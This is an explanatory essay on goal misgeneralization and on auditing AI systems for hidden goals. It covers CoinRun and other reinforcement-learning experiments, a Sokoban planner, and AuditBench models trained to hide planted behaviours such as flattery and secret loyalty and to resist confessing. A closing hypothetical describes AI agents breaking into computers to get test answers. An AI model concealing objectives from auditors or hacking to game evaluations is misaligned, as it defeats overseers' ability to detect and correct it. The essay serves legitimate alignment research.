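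Training can fail to teach the intended goal even when the data identify it. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward comes when the lamp lights up. The timing of the reward shows that it is for the light. But a system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward in training.

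### Experiments in which the goals came apart

In 2021 and 2022, researchers showed that a network trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which rewards and penalties shape its choice of actions, can still act competently in a new setting but towards the wrong goal. They called this *goal misgeneralization*.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow this partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following despite the penalties and did far worse than random movement, even though its inputs included its past rewards, which it could have used to detect the mistake.

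In training, "it visits the spheres in the right order" and "it follows its partner" both described the agent. After the change, only "it follows its partner" still did. In a separate test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck, so neither goal described its behavior.

Here are this experiment and four others, one more from Shah and colleagues (the last row) and the rest from Langosco and colleagues:

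| Training | Goals that fitted | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner knows the order of the spheres | Visit spheres in order; follow the partner | Partner uses a wrong order | Followed the partner |
| Coin always at the right-hand end, beside a wall | Get the coin; reach the wall; move right | Move the coin; let the agent pass through the wall | Kept moving right |
| Reward at a yellow line in a maze | Find the line; find something yellow | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem |
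| Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for opening chests | Open chests; collect keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys it didn't need |
| Ten worked examples of algebra, each with two unknowns | Ask only for unknown values; always ask something | A sum with no unknowns | Asked redundant questions |

The last system was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Given 6 + 2, it output a question about the value of 6. It had learned the task from examples in its prompt, so goal misgeneralization doesn't require training with rewards.

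### The agent that didn't want the coin

The second row of the table concerns CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. Before the coin was moved, the agent got it whenever it could, which made "it pursues the coin" seem the natural summary.

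This left two possible summaries, that the agent moves right or that it moves to the wall. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "it moves right" is the better summary.

The network also had a second output, the *critic*, which estimated future reward and had guided the agent's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. The network had therefore learned two different goals, neither of them the intended one, so a summary of "the network's goal" has to specify which output it describes.

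Counting coins would have been a poor test of the agent's goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.1% of levels where the coin's position was random. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.5%, just by running into it, so the agent's score doesn't show that it was seeking coins and often failing. The researchers also saw the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. They wrote the paper to promote their company's remedy, but the comparison with the random program doesn't depend on whether the remedy works.

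Sometimes no single goal fits a system's behaviour. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. In training, the game lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, but it collected apples too. Its behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

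More varied training mostly solved these problems. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. But it is hard to know in advance what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of these examples to go wrong, so they give little evidence of how common the problem is.

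A correlated goal can even survive some training examples that count against it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, discuss a theory that would explain this. For large n, it gives each candidate solution a cost of roughly

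n × ℓ + λ × log n,

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the lowest cost is the most probable. Suppose the intended goal has a loss that is lower by 0.001 but a complexity that is higher by 10. The simpler, wrong goal is then more probable until 0.001n exceeds 10 log n, which happens at about 117,000 examples. The theory is about ideal statistical inference, and ordinary training may not follow it closely.

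### A planner inside a Sokoban network

All the evidence so far comes from behaviour. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for a goal and a search inside a network. The network has about 1.3 million weights and plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In training, the network got 10 points for solving a puzzle and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step.

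The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, called *channels*, that match the layout of the board. The researchers identified 59 of them as *path channels*, which hold the plan. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. The network builds its plan like this:

1. It marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
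2. It extends these paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Clearing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time for the channels that plan the boxes' paths, but 53.2% for those that plan the agent's own path, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

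This is strong evidence that the network makes plans and acts on them. It is weaker evidence that the network looks for the shortest solution, as one might expect because every step lowers the score. The numbers in the path channels don't depend on a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one connects the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer path. "It prefers short paths" is therefore a good summary on ordinary puzzles but fails on one designed to exploit the mechanism.

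The network may still keep track of path length. It has a separate output that estimates future reward, and the researchers think this output probably counts the squares in the plan. But the network doesn't seem to use such a count to choose between paths.

The agent also often walks back and forth at the start of a puzzle before touching a box, which lowers its score and looks like a mistake. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers, explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP that much of the pacing disappeared when his team let the network process the same image several times before moving. The agent therefore seems to pace because this gives it more time to compute. The extra processing also raised the share of puzzles solved by about 5%, although the network failed some puzzles it had solved before. If we described the agent by its goal and assumed it immediately knows the best action,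 we would not predict any pacing.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose goal differs harmlessly from the training reward. Whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition is debatable. That definition requires a search for options that score highly on an objective represented inside the system, while this network's preference for a path lies partly in how fast paths grow. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say more cautiously that they found "sort of a value function". The analysis is also incomplete because the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They did find the main mechanisms in four other networks trained the same way.

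### Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Nobody has a comparable account of how a large language model chooses its actions. Researchers instead train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, then check whether an auditor who doesn't know what it is can find it. The researchers know the right answer in advance, as they do with networks that contain a planted algorithm.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. They trained the models to show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Several of their techniques come from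 an earlier study by Marks and colleagues (2025), *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten described the planted behaviour:

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
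| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A helper model writes openings for many replies, and the audited model continues them | 51.6% |
| The audited model writes the user's next message, for many prompts from a helper | 53.2% |
| The audited model continues many plain texts from a helper, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The last three tools hardly helped when the auditor had to write the prompts itself. Tools for reading or changing activations were less useful overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. A tool could also produce good evidence that the auditor ignored or failed to turn into the right guess.

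How often the behaviour was found depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. With the best tool, over 80% of investigations of models trained on documents found it. The gains were much smaller for models trained on conversations, and mostly disappeared with the stronger training against confession. The documents put a written description of the behaviour into the training data, which may make it easier to extract. A goal that arises in ordinary training might have no such description.

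These audits leave other things untested. Wrong guesses don't lower the score, though nine or more can accompany a right one, and the auditor of a real model wouldn't know which guess to believe. Each audited model also has one main behaviour that fits into a short phrase, while an ordinary model might have several conflicting tendencies or none worth reporting. Finally, many of the planted behaviours are closer to habits than goals. Finding that a model speaks against AI regulation, for example, doesn't show that it would plan to prevent regulation.

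Investigators of real incidents have no known correct goal to check their summary against. Suppose some AI agents break into another company's computers during a test. They might have wanted to take the answers, or to understand how the test's scorer works. These goals lead to different predictions, since hiding the answers better should discourage agents that want the answers, but not necessarily agents that want to understand the scorer. Even if investigators could tell which goal fitted better, a single incident can't establish that the goal would explain what the agents do elsewhere.

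### One goal or a collection of habits

The best argument for goal summaries is that they can predict behaviour in situations nobody has tried. "It follows its partner" predicts where Shah and colleagues' agent will go with any new partner and any arrangement of obstacles. A list of habits would have to be much longer to do the same. Hubinger and colleagues add that if a network chooses its actions by searching for ones that serve its mesa-objective, its behaviour should still serve that objective in new situations.

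The opposing view is that a goal summary treats a collection of habits as a single aim. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that learned programs will often behave like "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". Filan describes a similar view, which he attributes to the researcher Alex Turner, that a network that looks for cheese in a maze contains several competing tendencies, or *shards*. Some are towards the cheese and some away from it, and the strongest at any moment determines what the network does.

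Garriga-Alonso told Filan that this is probably more right than wrong for most trained networks, which may also have tendencies such as a tendency to move right. He thought his Sokoban network was a partial exception because its training strongly favoured the single goal of solving the puzzle, and solving these puzzles takes planning. So each view may be right about different systems, and a network trained on many loosely related tasks is less likely to have a single goal than one trained on a single game.

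Even a system with only one apparent goal may pursue it by a method that works in few settings. Garriga-Alonso's team studied another network that solved mazes by filling in dead ends. It blocked every open square that had walls on three sides, treated the blocked squares as walls, and repeated this until only the route was left. The summary "it finds the way to the exit" implies that the network will succeed in any maze. But every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so this method never fills in a loop. In a maze with loops, it can leave several routes or none clearly marked.

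The CoinRun agent can be described by a goal, "to be as far right as possible", or by a habit of moving right. Both descriptions predict the same behavior on most levels. They differ on a level where the only way to the right begins with a long detour to the left. If the agent takes the detour on levels unlike any in its training, that is good evidence for the goal. If it keeps pushing against the obstacle, the habit is the better summary, unless the detour is too hard for it to find.
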